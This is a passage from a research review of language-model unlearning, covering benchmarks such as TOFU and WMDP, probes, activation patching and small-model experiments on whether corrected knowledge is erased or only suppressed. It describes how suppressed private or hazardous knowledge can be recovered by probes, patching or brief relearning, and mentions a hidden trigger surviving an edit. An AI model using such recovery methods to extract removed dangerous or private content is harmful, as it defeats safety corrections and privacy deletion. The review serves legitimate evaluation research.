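# Probing a Model's Internals to Test Whether a Corrected Behavior Is Still Represented

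## How a model's behavior is corrected and how its hidden states are read

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Before releasing one, developers usually train it further so that it stops reciting private data, explaining how to culture a pathogen, or doing other things they object to. This correction may destroy whatever in the network supported the behavior (erasure), or it may leave that support in place and only keep it from affecting the output (suppression). Both can produce the same outputs. To tell them apart, researchers search the numbers the network computes while producing an answer for traces of what the correction was meant to remove.

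The difference between suppressing a fact and deleting it matters in practice. Zhang, Lin and colleagues note in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) that privacy laws in Europe and California let people demand the deletion of their data. A suppressed fact remains in the model, where somebody could still extract it.

### A model and its invented authors

The usual test case is deliberately artificial, so that a model can have learned the facts only from the dataset made for the test. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. One question is about the genre in which the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes, and the answer is historical fiction. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, by continuing its training on the whole set. Its score for word overlap with the correct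 answers rose from 0.36 to 0.98.

The fine-tuned network is the original model. The correction must remove its knowledge of 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, whose questions form the forget set, while preserving its answers about everyone else, the retain set. Researchers call this unlearning, which means removing specified knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The result is the corrected model. For comparison, Maini and colleagues also fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama-2-7B on the retain set alone. This reference model was not trained on the forgotten authors, so it is the standard for judging whether a correction really removed them. Building such a model for real people would be very expensive because it would mean repeating the entire pretraining without them. Because TOFU's authors are invented, only the short fine-tuning needs repeating, which helps explain why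 *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU "the de facto testbed" for language-model unlearning.

Two other benchmarks come up often. MUSE tests whether a model still recalls news articles and books, word for word and in substance. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities.

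### From hidden states to words

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the MLPs often retrieve facts. Each part adds its result to the vector it received, so information from early layers can persist into later ones. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so a 20-token question produces 640 hidden states, each containing 4,096 numbers.

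Only the last layer's hidden state feeds directly into the choice of the next token. The model multiplies that vector, R, by a matrix W with one row for every token in its vocabulary, then adds a constant vector b. The result, V = WR + b, contains a score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, where the probability of token i is exp(V_i) divided by the sum of exp(V_j) over all tokens j. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a token whose logit is two points higher than another's is always about 7.4 times as likely.

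A small change at this last step can therefore have a large effect on the model's replies. If the score of "Historical" is lowered by a few points after the question about Carmen Montenegro, the model stops giving the right answer, even if the 32 layers below are unchanged.

### The main kinds of correction

In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with the answers they want, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both probabilities against those from a frozen copy of the starting model.

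Most unlearning methods use the same techniques to delete what a model has learned. The crudest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the forget-set answers less and less likely. Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon produces gibberish, because the loss has no upper limit and the method keeps pushing it higher. To counter this, GradDiff (gradient difference) combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

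Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats each forget-set answer as the rejected answer in a preference pair that has no preferred answer. Let r be the probability that the model now gives the answer, divided by the probability it gave before the correction. NPO minimizes the average of (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where β is a fixed positive number. NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with a weight of 2r^β/(1 + r^β), which equals 1 at the start and shrinks toward 0 as the answer becomes unlikely. The model still drifts, but far more slowly than under gradient ascent. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimNPO, which drops the comparison with the model before the correction and adjusts for the length of the answer.

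Another approach trains the model to give a different answer. Maini and colleagues kept the forget-set questions and replaced the answers with "I do not know the answer" or one of about a hundred variants. IdkNLL trains the model on these new answers by supervised fine-tuning, while IdkDPO uses preference pairs that rank the refusal above the original answer.

RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, targets the hidden states at a chosen layer. Training pushes them toward a random vector on text from the forget set and keeps them close to their original values on text from the retain set. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that this can lower scores on WMDP's biology questions without much harm to scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

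Every unlearning method in this list except RMU computes its training signal from the probabilities of output tokens. Once those probabilities are right, there is no error left to train on, so information in the hidden states can remain. RMU changes the hidden states directly, but it can move a vector somewhere unfamiliar without erasing the information in it, so the old fact may survive in a distorted form.

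### Building a probe

A probe is a small classifier or decoder that researchers train on a model's hidden states to predict some property. The model stays frozen throughout. Suppose the property is whether an author from the forget set writes historical fiction. A linear probe for it takes five steps:

1. Run questions about the authors through the corrected model and save the hidden state at one layer and one position, say the last token of each question.
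2. Label each saved vector with the truth: 1 if the author writes historical fiction, 0 if not.
3. Split the examples into a training part and a held-out part. All questions about one author belong on the same side, or the probe can learn to recognize the author and look up the label.
4. Fit the probe on the training part. It multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. Fitting means adjusting the weights until the predictions match the labels.
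5. Measure its success on the held-out part, and repeat the procedure for other layers.

The usual measure is accuracy or AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the probe does well on held-out examples, the property is decodable.

Steps 3 and 5 matter most. The largest TOFU forget set has 400 questions. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit practically any labeling of 400 vectors without error, even a random one, so its success on the training part doesn't show that the model still represents the corrected behavior.

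A probe's success on held-out examples can also be misleading. Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to invent each author's name to suit a birthplace, gender and year of birth, and to include the full name in every question. A probe for birthplace could therefore do rather well from the name alone, even if the network never learned where anyone was born. Running the same probe on the reference model would reveal this.

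A generative probe produces text, whereas a linear probe can only choose among labels that the researcher thought of beforehand. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, take a copy of the corrected model's own final matrix and retrain it to produce forget-set answers from the hidden states of an earlier layer, then test it on forget-set questions held out of its training. The right answer to one question from the MUSE news set is 2005, the year in which Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The model answers 2004 after unlearning with NPO and 2000 after SimNPO, but in both cases the probe at layer 28, three below the top, gives 2005. The researchers picked this question for display, so it illustrates the pattern they were looking for but is little evidence of how often it occurs.

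### Comparing models and moving hidden states between them

Researchers can also compare hidden states across models without training anything, commonly with centered kernel alignment (CKA). They run the same inputs through two models and measure, within each model, how similar each input's hidden state is to every other input's. CKA then scores how well the two patterns of similarity agree, from 0 to 1. Because it compares patterns, not individual numbers, the two models don't have to store information in the same coordinates. Researchers hope that a corrected model that has truly lost the forget set will show much the same pattern as the reference model.

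Activation patching intervenes in a model's computation. The researcher runs the model on some input, replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with one saved from another run or another model, lets the remaining layers finish, and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. *TULIP* (2026) reports that a model that had never learned the forget set produced the right token for every item in it when given a single hidden state from a model that had learned it. The second model's later layers cannot have supplied the facts, so the hidden state must have carried them, and those layers must be a general readout that works even on facts the model never learned. A correction that only disturbs the readout would therefore leave the fact in the hidden state.

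### Decodable, used, recoverable

It is easy to confuse three separate questions: whether a probe can decode the concept, whether the model uses it, and whether someone can bring back the original behavior. An answer to one does not settle the other two.

Information is decodable if a given kind of probe can extract it from the hidden states, and it is used if the model's output depends on it. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will detect these as readily as anything else. To test for use, researchers have to change or delete the information and see whether the output changes. A behavior is recoverable if a small change, such as a reworded prompt, an altered activation or a brief round of fine-tuning, brings it back, in which case the model had a latent capability. In the relearning test, researchers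 briefly fine-tune the corrected model on the forgotten material and compare how fast the behavior returns with how fast the reference model learns it for the first time.

A model trained to say "I don't know" can still represent the facts it no longer states. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) took hidden states from one such model, IdkNLL, and patched them into the original model, whose later layers can still use the facts. They scored the result from 0, where the original model answers as well as it did before patching, to 1, where it does as badly as with hidden states from the reference model. The average over 361 forget-set items was 0.076. The IdkNLL model's hidden states therefore still held nearly all of the tested knowledge in a form the original model's later layers could use, although training had steered the IdkNLL model's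 own replies away from it.

Yes-or-no questions were the one exception to this average, scoring 0.624 while every other type stayed below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" and so forces a deeper change, whereas it has no bearing on the title of a book. To test whether the behavior could be restored, they fine-tuned corrected models from eight methods on the forget set for a single pass. Models that had seemed to forget regained their answers far faster than the reference model learned them. Because this result covers the methods as a group, it makes recovery likely for the IdkNLL model but does not quite establish it.

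The birthplace probe could succeed on the reference model even though that model has no removed fact to recover, because the birthplace can be decoded from the author's name. A fact may also be recoverable when no probe finds it, because probes read only the hidden states that the tested prompts produce, and the weights may store information that those prompts don't activate.

### What the output leaves open

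A model that declines every question about Carmen Montenegro behaves the same whether the facts about her are gone or blocked, so behavioral tests cannot distinguish the two cases. Maini and colleagues raised this difficulty when they introduced TOFU, and they also warned that unlearning might change replies only for wording close to that used in the tests. Even a wrong answer is weak evidence that a fact is gone, because the right answer may have kept all of its old probability and fallen to second place. Examining the output probabilities would reveal this, but the model computes them in its final step, after any suppression has taken effect.

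Barez and colleagues add that two networks with identical outputs can carry out quite different computations, and that behavioral tests "can only confirm presence". One correct answer about Carmen Montenegro proves that the fact survived the correction. But a model could refuse a thousand times and still retain the fact, which another rewording or a few minutes of fine-tuning could recover.

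## What a probe result can and cannot show in principle

A probe's result can mislead just as a model's output can, and a few tiny artificial networks are enough to show most of the ways this happens.

### A secret that never reaches the output

Suppose a network's last hidden state is (2, 1, s), where s is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The vocabulary has three tokens, and the rows of the output matrix W are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The logits are 2, 1 and 0 for either value of s, which gives token probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Samples from the network therefore carry no information about s, however many are drawn, but a probe that outputs the sign of the third number identifies s every time.

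The secret would also have no effect on the probabilities if the third column of W were (5, 5, 5) instead of zero, because it would shift all three logits equally. In general, a direction in the hidden state has no effect on the probabilities when W maps it to a vector with equal entries. Reisizadeh and colleagues build a theorem on this fact. They call a unit vector v ε-insensitive if a step of length one along v changes every logit by at most ε, after subtracting a shift common to all of them. In the example, the secret's direction has ε = 0.

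They then write the hidden state as R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ. Here r₀ is the average hidden state, μ_S is the average position along v for a given secret S, ζ is the remaining deviation along v, and ξ is everything perpendicular to v. With C for the context (the prompt and the text so far) and Z for the next token, the theorem has two parts:

- I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)
- I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

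I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero for unrelated quantities and one bit when one quantity is a fair coin toss and the other determines its result. τ² is the variance of ζ, and N is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. If μ_S is Gaussian with variance 3 and τ² is 1, the hidden state contains at least one bit of information about the secret. With ε = 0.1, the output contains at most 0.04 bits. The lower bound depends on the layers below and the upper bound on W, so Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that a correction can suppress the secret in the output without erasing anything from the hidden state.

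The conclusion is right for the three-number network, but the theorem does not establish it for language models because they don't satisfy its assumption that ζ and ξ are independent of the context and the secret. The same prompt always produces the same hidden state, so R is a fixed function of C, which makes ζ a function of C and S. Such a function can be independent of C and S only if it is constant, but the theorem needs ζ to vary with variance τ². Injecting random noise into the network would not help much. Since r₀ is one overall average, the hidden state would then depend on the prompt only through the secret.

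The lower bound is also uninformative when the secret takes finitely many values, as a genre, a birthplace or a year does. The entropy power of such a secret is zero, so the bound reduces to I(S; R) ≥ 0, which is always true. In the three-number network, the hidden state holds one bit about s, but the bound is still zero.

The upper bound holds trivially. The model draws the token Z from probabilities that depend only on C, so given C, Z is independent of the secret S, and I(S; Z | C) is zero for any W. This measure therefore cannot detect leakage. It is zero even for an original model that answers every question correctly, because the question already determines both the true answer and the reply's probabilities.

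The construction itself still holds, and it needs neither noise nor a Gaussian. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves a cleaner version. For any starting model, it constructs a second model that gives the same output on every input, but whose hidden layer also contains all the features of the original model, before forgetting, connected to the output by weights of zero. A linear probe can recover from this second model anything it could recover from the original. If the starting model is a reference model, the second model passes every output test the reference model passes, while still containing everything it should have forgotten. The simplest real case is deleting an image classifier's output unit for one class. Its accuracy on that class drops to zero, but its hidden layers do not change.

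This proves that such models can exist, so outputs alone cannot prove removal. It does not show that unlearning produces them. A real language model's W has tens of thousands of rows and only a few thousand columns, so it may well have no perfectly insensitive direction, only nearly insensitive ones. This limit does not apply to earlier layers, because the layers after them can discard information in many ways. Experiments are needed to show whether NPO or IdkDPO produces such models, and those of Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest that common methods often do.

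### What the prompt already contains

If a probe succeeds, the information is in the hidden state, but it may have come from the prompt rather than from anything the model learned.

The data-processing inequality is a basic result in information theory that no computation on data can increase the information the data hold about something else. A model with fixed weights computes its hidden states from the prompt, so they cannot hold more information about any property than the prompt does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) adds that they cannot hold less either if no two inputs ever produce the same hidden states, because the input could then be recovered from them.

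They assumed this proviso because two long lists of real numbers are very unlikely to match exactly. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved it for the standard kind of language model. If the weights start out random and training takes any finite number of ordinary gradient steps, then with probability one, no two prompts share the same hidden state at their last token. They also found no matches in billions of comparisons on six models, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's hidden states. The algorithm works from left to right, trying tokens from the vocabulary at each position until the computed state matches the observed one. Coarse rounding can break the guarantee, but *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2, for example, meets all of the guarantee's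 conditions.

This is a problem for defining erasure by mutual information. Unlearning by gradient descent should also preserve the property, since the proof relies on the smoothness of the training steps and not on what they reward. The original model, the corrected model, the reference model and even an untrained network with random weights then all hold the same mutual information about any feature of the prompts. I(S; R), the quantity in Reisizadeh and colleagues' lower bound, is therefore the same for all of them and cannot distinguish suppression from erasure.

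Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask how easily a probe can extract a property. Their own measurements show that a probe can miss information that is present. They trained probes to find the part of speech of words in eleven languages, using the hidden states of BERT, an earlier language model, and for comparison fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. In principle one can compute the fastText vector from BERT's hidden state, so BERT cannot hold less information. But in six of the eleven languages the probes' estimate of the information was lower for BERT, in Basque by 2% of the total uncertainty. The probes didn't have enough training data to learn to extract all of the information in BERT's hidden states.

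Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this idea an exact definition. Choose a family V of allowed probes, for example all linear ones, including those that ignore the hidden state. For each probe, take the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct answer. Let H_V(S | R) be the lowest average that any probe in V can reach when it sees the hidden state R, and H_V(S) the lowest it can reach without R. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

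I_V(R → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | R)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, but for a restricted family it can be far smaller. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message in code, which in principle reveals the enemy's plans but is useless to anyone who cannot decipher it. Deciphering the message increases its usable information but, by the data-processing inequality, cannot increase its mutual information with the plans.

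The same can happen between two layers of a network. Let a hidden state consist of two numbers, a and b, each +1 or −1 at random, and let the secret be their product. The product is +1 at two opposite corners of a square, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 at the other two. A linear probe can do no better than assign 50% probability to each value every time, so the usable information for such probes is zero. If the next layer computes ab and stores it as a third number, the usable information rises to one bit. A concept may therefore first become decodable in a late layer even though no new information has entered the network. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

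The right choice of V depends on who would use the information. For the model itself, V is the family of computations its remaining layers could perform. For an attacker with access to the weights, V is whatever the attacker has the resources to train.

Even when a probe finds usable information, the result doesn't show where the concept came from. This matters for corrections because some concepts can be read directly from the prompt, such as its language or whether it mentions a pathogen. A probe for these will succeed on almost any competent model. A model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens has to distinguish them from other questions, so a probe that decodes the topic isn't evidence that the model still knows how to culture a pathogen.

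Other facts are missing from the prompt and must come from the weights. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 500 invented authors to decide who is left-handed, then train a model on the results. The question "Is this author left-handed?" contains no information about the result. If the tosses are treated as the random quantity, the data-processing inequality becomes useful again, because a hidden state can then contain no more information about them than the prompt and the weights together. A reference model's weights contain no information about the tosses, so any probe on it, however elaborate, will be right about half the time on authors missing from the probe's training labels. If a probe on the corrected model gets 90 out of 100 such authors right, the information must have come from the model's weights, since the odds of doing that well by guessing are below one in a quadrillion.

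The baseline from a reference model can be well above chance, because the possible answers to a factual question are seldom equally likely and the prompt often contains a clue. In TOFU, for example, an author's name can hint at their birthplace. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a linear probe identified 98.2% of the images in a forgotten class from the original classifier's hidden states. It also identified 45.1% from the hidden states of a classifier that was not trained on the class, while random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

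### Whether the probe learned the task by itself

In the coin-toss example, splitting the data by author keeps the probe from succeeding by memorizing the answers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) presents a way to measure how much of a probe's success could come from such memorizing.

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "run" might always be tagged as a preposition. Nothing ELMo had learned about grammar could help with this task, so a probe could do well only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. Memorization also worked on the test sentences, because most of their words had occurred in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as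 its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes were about equally accurate on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units did almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the most popular way of keeping probes simple, did not reliably raise selectivity.

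Selectivity can also reveal a difference that barely shows up in accuracy. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognizing individual words.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between a probe that has learned a task and a representation that encodes it. They argue that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of the information in a representation, and that penalizing a probe for memorizing is arbitrary because much of knowing a language is memory. This is hard to fault as a point about information, but it matters less for unlearning, where researchers want to know whether the fact came from the corrected model or from the labels they gave the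 probe.

Low selectivity is also ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite. This may be because a rich hidden state makes words easy to recognize, which helps any probe with the control task. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) propose a measure that doesn't require subtracting control-task accuracy. They count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, and this count takes the probe's complexity into account.

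A control task can rule out only the shortcuts it was designed to test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

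On TOFU, researchers could check for leaks between the training and held-out questions by assigning each author a random birthplace and training a control probe to predict it. If the split by author is clean, that probe should do no better than chance on the held-out questions. The check matters most for large probes because they can memorize more answers. A generative probe that retrains the whole output matrix of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million adjustable weights, easily enough to memorize a few hundred answers.

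### When a probe finds nothing

One well-controlled, successful probe is enough to show that a concept is decodable. A failed probe shows much less, because the concept is absent only if every possible probe fails, at every layer and on every prompt, and nobody can try them all. For linear probes alone, however, there is an exact test of whether any of them could succeed.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss function, if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every class. Convex losses include cross-entropy, which researchers normally use to train probes. Replacing each hidden state with the average of its class cannot raise a linear probe's average loss, because the loss is convex. If the class averages are equal, this replacement makes all the hidden states identical,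 so the probe gives the same answer for every example. Its original loss was therefore at least as high as that of a constant guess. If the averages differ, tilting a constant probe slightly toward the difference lowers its cross-entropy.

A linear probe can miss a difference that completely separates two classes. For example, a hidden state might be a single number, x, that is +1 or −1 with equal probability in class A and always 0 in class B. Both classes average 0, so a linear probe trained on equal numbers from each will assign every input a 50% probability of being in class A. A quadratic probe, which can use x², classifies every input correctly because x² is 1 in class A and 0 in class B.

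Even for linear probes, the theorem covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not one. A rule that answers A when x is above 0.5 still gets half of class A and all of class B right, an accuracy of 75%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about AUROC, which measures only ranking. If x is +1 in three quarters of class A and −3 in the rest, its average is still 0, but a random member of A has a higher x than a member of B three times out of four, for an AUROC of 0.75.

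Belrose and colleagues turned the theorem into an eraser called LEACE, which makes the class averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible. It rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the concept, and then undoes the rescaling. He and colleagues point out that the averages become exactly equal only on the data used to fit the eraser. A linear probe trained on that data performs at chance by construction, so its failure does not show how a probe would perform on new data.

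A signal can also be undetectable in the whole population but detectable within subgroups. In the earlier example with the secret ab, linear probes fail overall, but among the states with a = +1 the secret equals b. He and colleagues found this pattern in chest X-rays, where they used LEACE to hide whether a patient had a chest tube. Their attack on the full erased dataset did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but they could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

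A model's output can reveal a secret that no linear probe finds in its last hidden state. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows how, and its argument applies directly to a simple example. The hidden state is (a, b), where a and b are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the secret is their product ab. Four tokens have the rows (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the output matrix W, so the token with the highest logit identifies a and b, and therefore the secret. Each logit is a linear function of the hidden state, so a linear probe can't recover the secret from it, but choosing the largest logit is a nonlinear step. Language models choose their tokens this way, so a failed linear probe doesn't rule out that the model still uses the information.

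Nonlinear probes can find information that linear probes miss. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) confirms that they can recover concepts after linear erasure, and Reisizadeh and colleagues report that their generative probe extracted text from RMU models in which linear probes had found nothing. But if a nonlinear probe also fails, the result shows only that a larger family of probes cannot recover the information. Belrose and colleagues suspect that erasing a concept against all nonlinear probes is impossible without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could store a fact in what amounts to an encrypted form that no feasible probe could read. There is no sign that ordinary training does this, but a failed probe cannot rule it out.

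A probe's failure at one layer does not show that probes would fail at other layers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues bound how well a linear probe can do at a chosen layer after an edit removes a few directions from it, but the bound does not cover earlier or later layers. When they used such an edit against a hidden trigger in an image classifier, the trigger remained in the earlier layers and worked again after one to ten training steps.

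Sample size sets a last limit, and its effect on a negative result can be quantified. Xu and colleagues bound how far a measurement of usable information can be from the true value. Part of the bound depends on the complexity of the probe family. The rest is 2B√(2 log(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of examples, 1 − 2δ is the confidence level, and B limits how extreme the probe's log-probabilities may be. For the 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set, 95% confidence, and probes that never give an answer less than a 5% chance (so B is about 3), this second part is 0.81 in natural-log units, while a yes-or-no fact contains only 0.69. The bound is a worst case and actual errors are usually smaller, but reducing this part to 0.05 would take more than 100,000 examples.

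## Experiments on small models whose contents are known

Nobody knows exactly what a commercial language model contained before a correction, so there is little to check a probe's result against. Some researchers therefore invent a task, train a small network on it, and try to delete part of what the network learned. They know the rules behind the data and can generate as many new test examples as they need.

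### Counting letters and deleting plot twists

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning changes a network's abilities or only how the network uses them. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters on strings of the letters a, b and c. A code in front of each string specified the task, such as counting the a's among the last 40 letters. In one version, the network counted a's in 99.9% of the counting exercises in pretraining and b's in 0.1%. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings with exactly one more b than a. A network that can count a's can get all of these right by counting the a's and adding one.

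The network apparently learned this shortcut. It became bad at counting a's, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of that ability and made the network worse at the new task. The researchers call such a small addition on top of an otherwise intact ability a wrapper. Linear probes could still read the number of a's from the hidden states, in most runs about as well as in the original network.

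Deleting neurons gave better evidence than probing. The number of a's is a property of the prompt, so a probe might do part of the counting itself, and the researchers had no probe results for this task from a network that had never learned to count, for comparison. Deleting neurons involves no training, so whatever produced the right counts afterward must already have been in the network.

Jain and colleagues also ran a relearning test, called reverse fine-tuning. In the hardest case, the corrected network needed about 3,000 steps to count a's perfectly again. A network that had only learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights). The corrected network's head start was modest there, but in easier cases the ability came back within 100 to 1,000 steps. It returned about as fast when the researchers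 had deliberately trained the network to answer incorrectly, reporting the number of b's whenever the task was to count a's.

A further experiment gave the counting task three codes. In pretraining, the first code appeared with all three letters and the other two only with a. After fine-tuning to count b's under the first code, the network could no longer count a's under that code. It still counted a's perfectly under the other two codes, provided that it had seen enough b exercises in pretraining. The ability was latent in this report's sense, since changing the prompt restored it.

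For a more realistic test, the researchers trained models with 91 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and labeled with features such as "Twist". They then tried to remove the ability to write twists in three ways: by fine-tuning only on stories without twists, by also putting the "Twist" label on stories that had none, or by using that label for stories with foreshadowing. A reference model had seen no twist stories in pretraining. Linear probes for twists were slightly less accurate on the corrected models than on the original, but clearly more accurate than on the reference model. Then the researchers trained all the models on twist stories and measured how often they wrote one:

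| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twist stories left out | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Also false "Twist" labels | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Also foreshadowing labeled "Twist" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Reference model | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Only the model with false labels started at the same level as the reference model, so it gives the fairest comparison. Even there the difference is uncertain, because nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth. This suggests samples of about 16 stories, so 56% against 31% would be nine stories against five. The loss on twist stories is more convincing, because in the corrected models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the reference model never reached.

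Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities, but they mostly used learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining. At the higher of these rates, the probes found more damage. In another setup, they used a tool called Tracr to write a counting program directly into a transformer's weights. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, they could revive the program by retraining at 0.0001, but after fine-tuning at 0.1, they could not. Fine-tuning can therefore destroy an ability, at least at rates that developers normally avoid.

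### Deleting half the rules of a grammar

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) examines how fast an ability disappears and how this depends on the learning rate. The experiments use transformers with 12.6 million parameters, trained on an artificial language with 24 symbols. Each sequence starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with an ordered pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six equally likely pairs at each level. These pairs are synonyms, because they stand for the same symbol. No pair belongs to two symbols, so someone who knows the rules can work back from the 16 tokens to the starting symbol.

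The grammar allows 24 × 6^15 sequences, or about 11 trillion, and the network was pretrained on 128 million of them. To predict the next token well, it had to learn which symbols the earlier tokens stand for. By the end of pretraining, swapping one synonym for another hardly changed the hidden state used for the prediction.

The researchers then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences from the reduced grammar. They added no penalty for using a deleted rule.

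In the generation test, one of several, they had the network write 8,192 sequences, worked out the rules behind each one, and counted how often it had used a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, the rate was one half.

To look inside, they took a sequence x from the reduced grammar and replaced one kept rule with a deleted synonym to get a second sequence, Rx. They compared the two hidden states after the last layer, at the second-to-last token, where the network predicts the final one:

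q^R = (1/d) × the average of ĥ(x)·ĥ(Rx)

Here ĥ is the hidden state after rescaling each of its d = 512 numbers to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the unmodified sequences. If the network treats the two synonyms alike, q^R is close to 1. As a baseline, the researchers computed the same score after replacing the symbol itself with a different one. Suppose "couch" and "sofa" are synonyms and fine-tuning uses only "couch". The score then measures whether "sofa" still produces the same hidden state as "couch", and the baseline makes the same comparison between "piano" and "couch".

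They also trained linear probes to identify the symbol behind a group of tokens. They fitted each probe only on sequences made with kept rules and tested it on sequences where the group used a deleted rule. The probe therefore could not learn the deleted rules from its labels, which is the problem control tasks were meant to detect. The prompt also gives almost no clue, since the researchers drew the rules at random. A probe that scores well above chance (1 in 24) must be relying on what the network learned in pretraining.

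### Fast suppression, slow decay

The rate at which the network used the deleted rules soon fell from one half to nearly zero at every level, starting with the rules that produce tokens directly. The time this took grew roughly as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept per symbol and ℓ is the level, counted from the bottom. With three rules kept per symbol, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one.

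Meanwhile q^R stayed close to 1 and began to fall toward the baseline only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the network could still use deleted rules in its input. When the earlier part of a sequence used deleted rules and the right continuation used only kept rules, the network's predictions remained close to the best possible.

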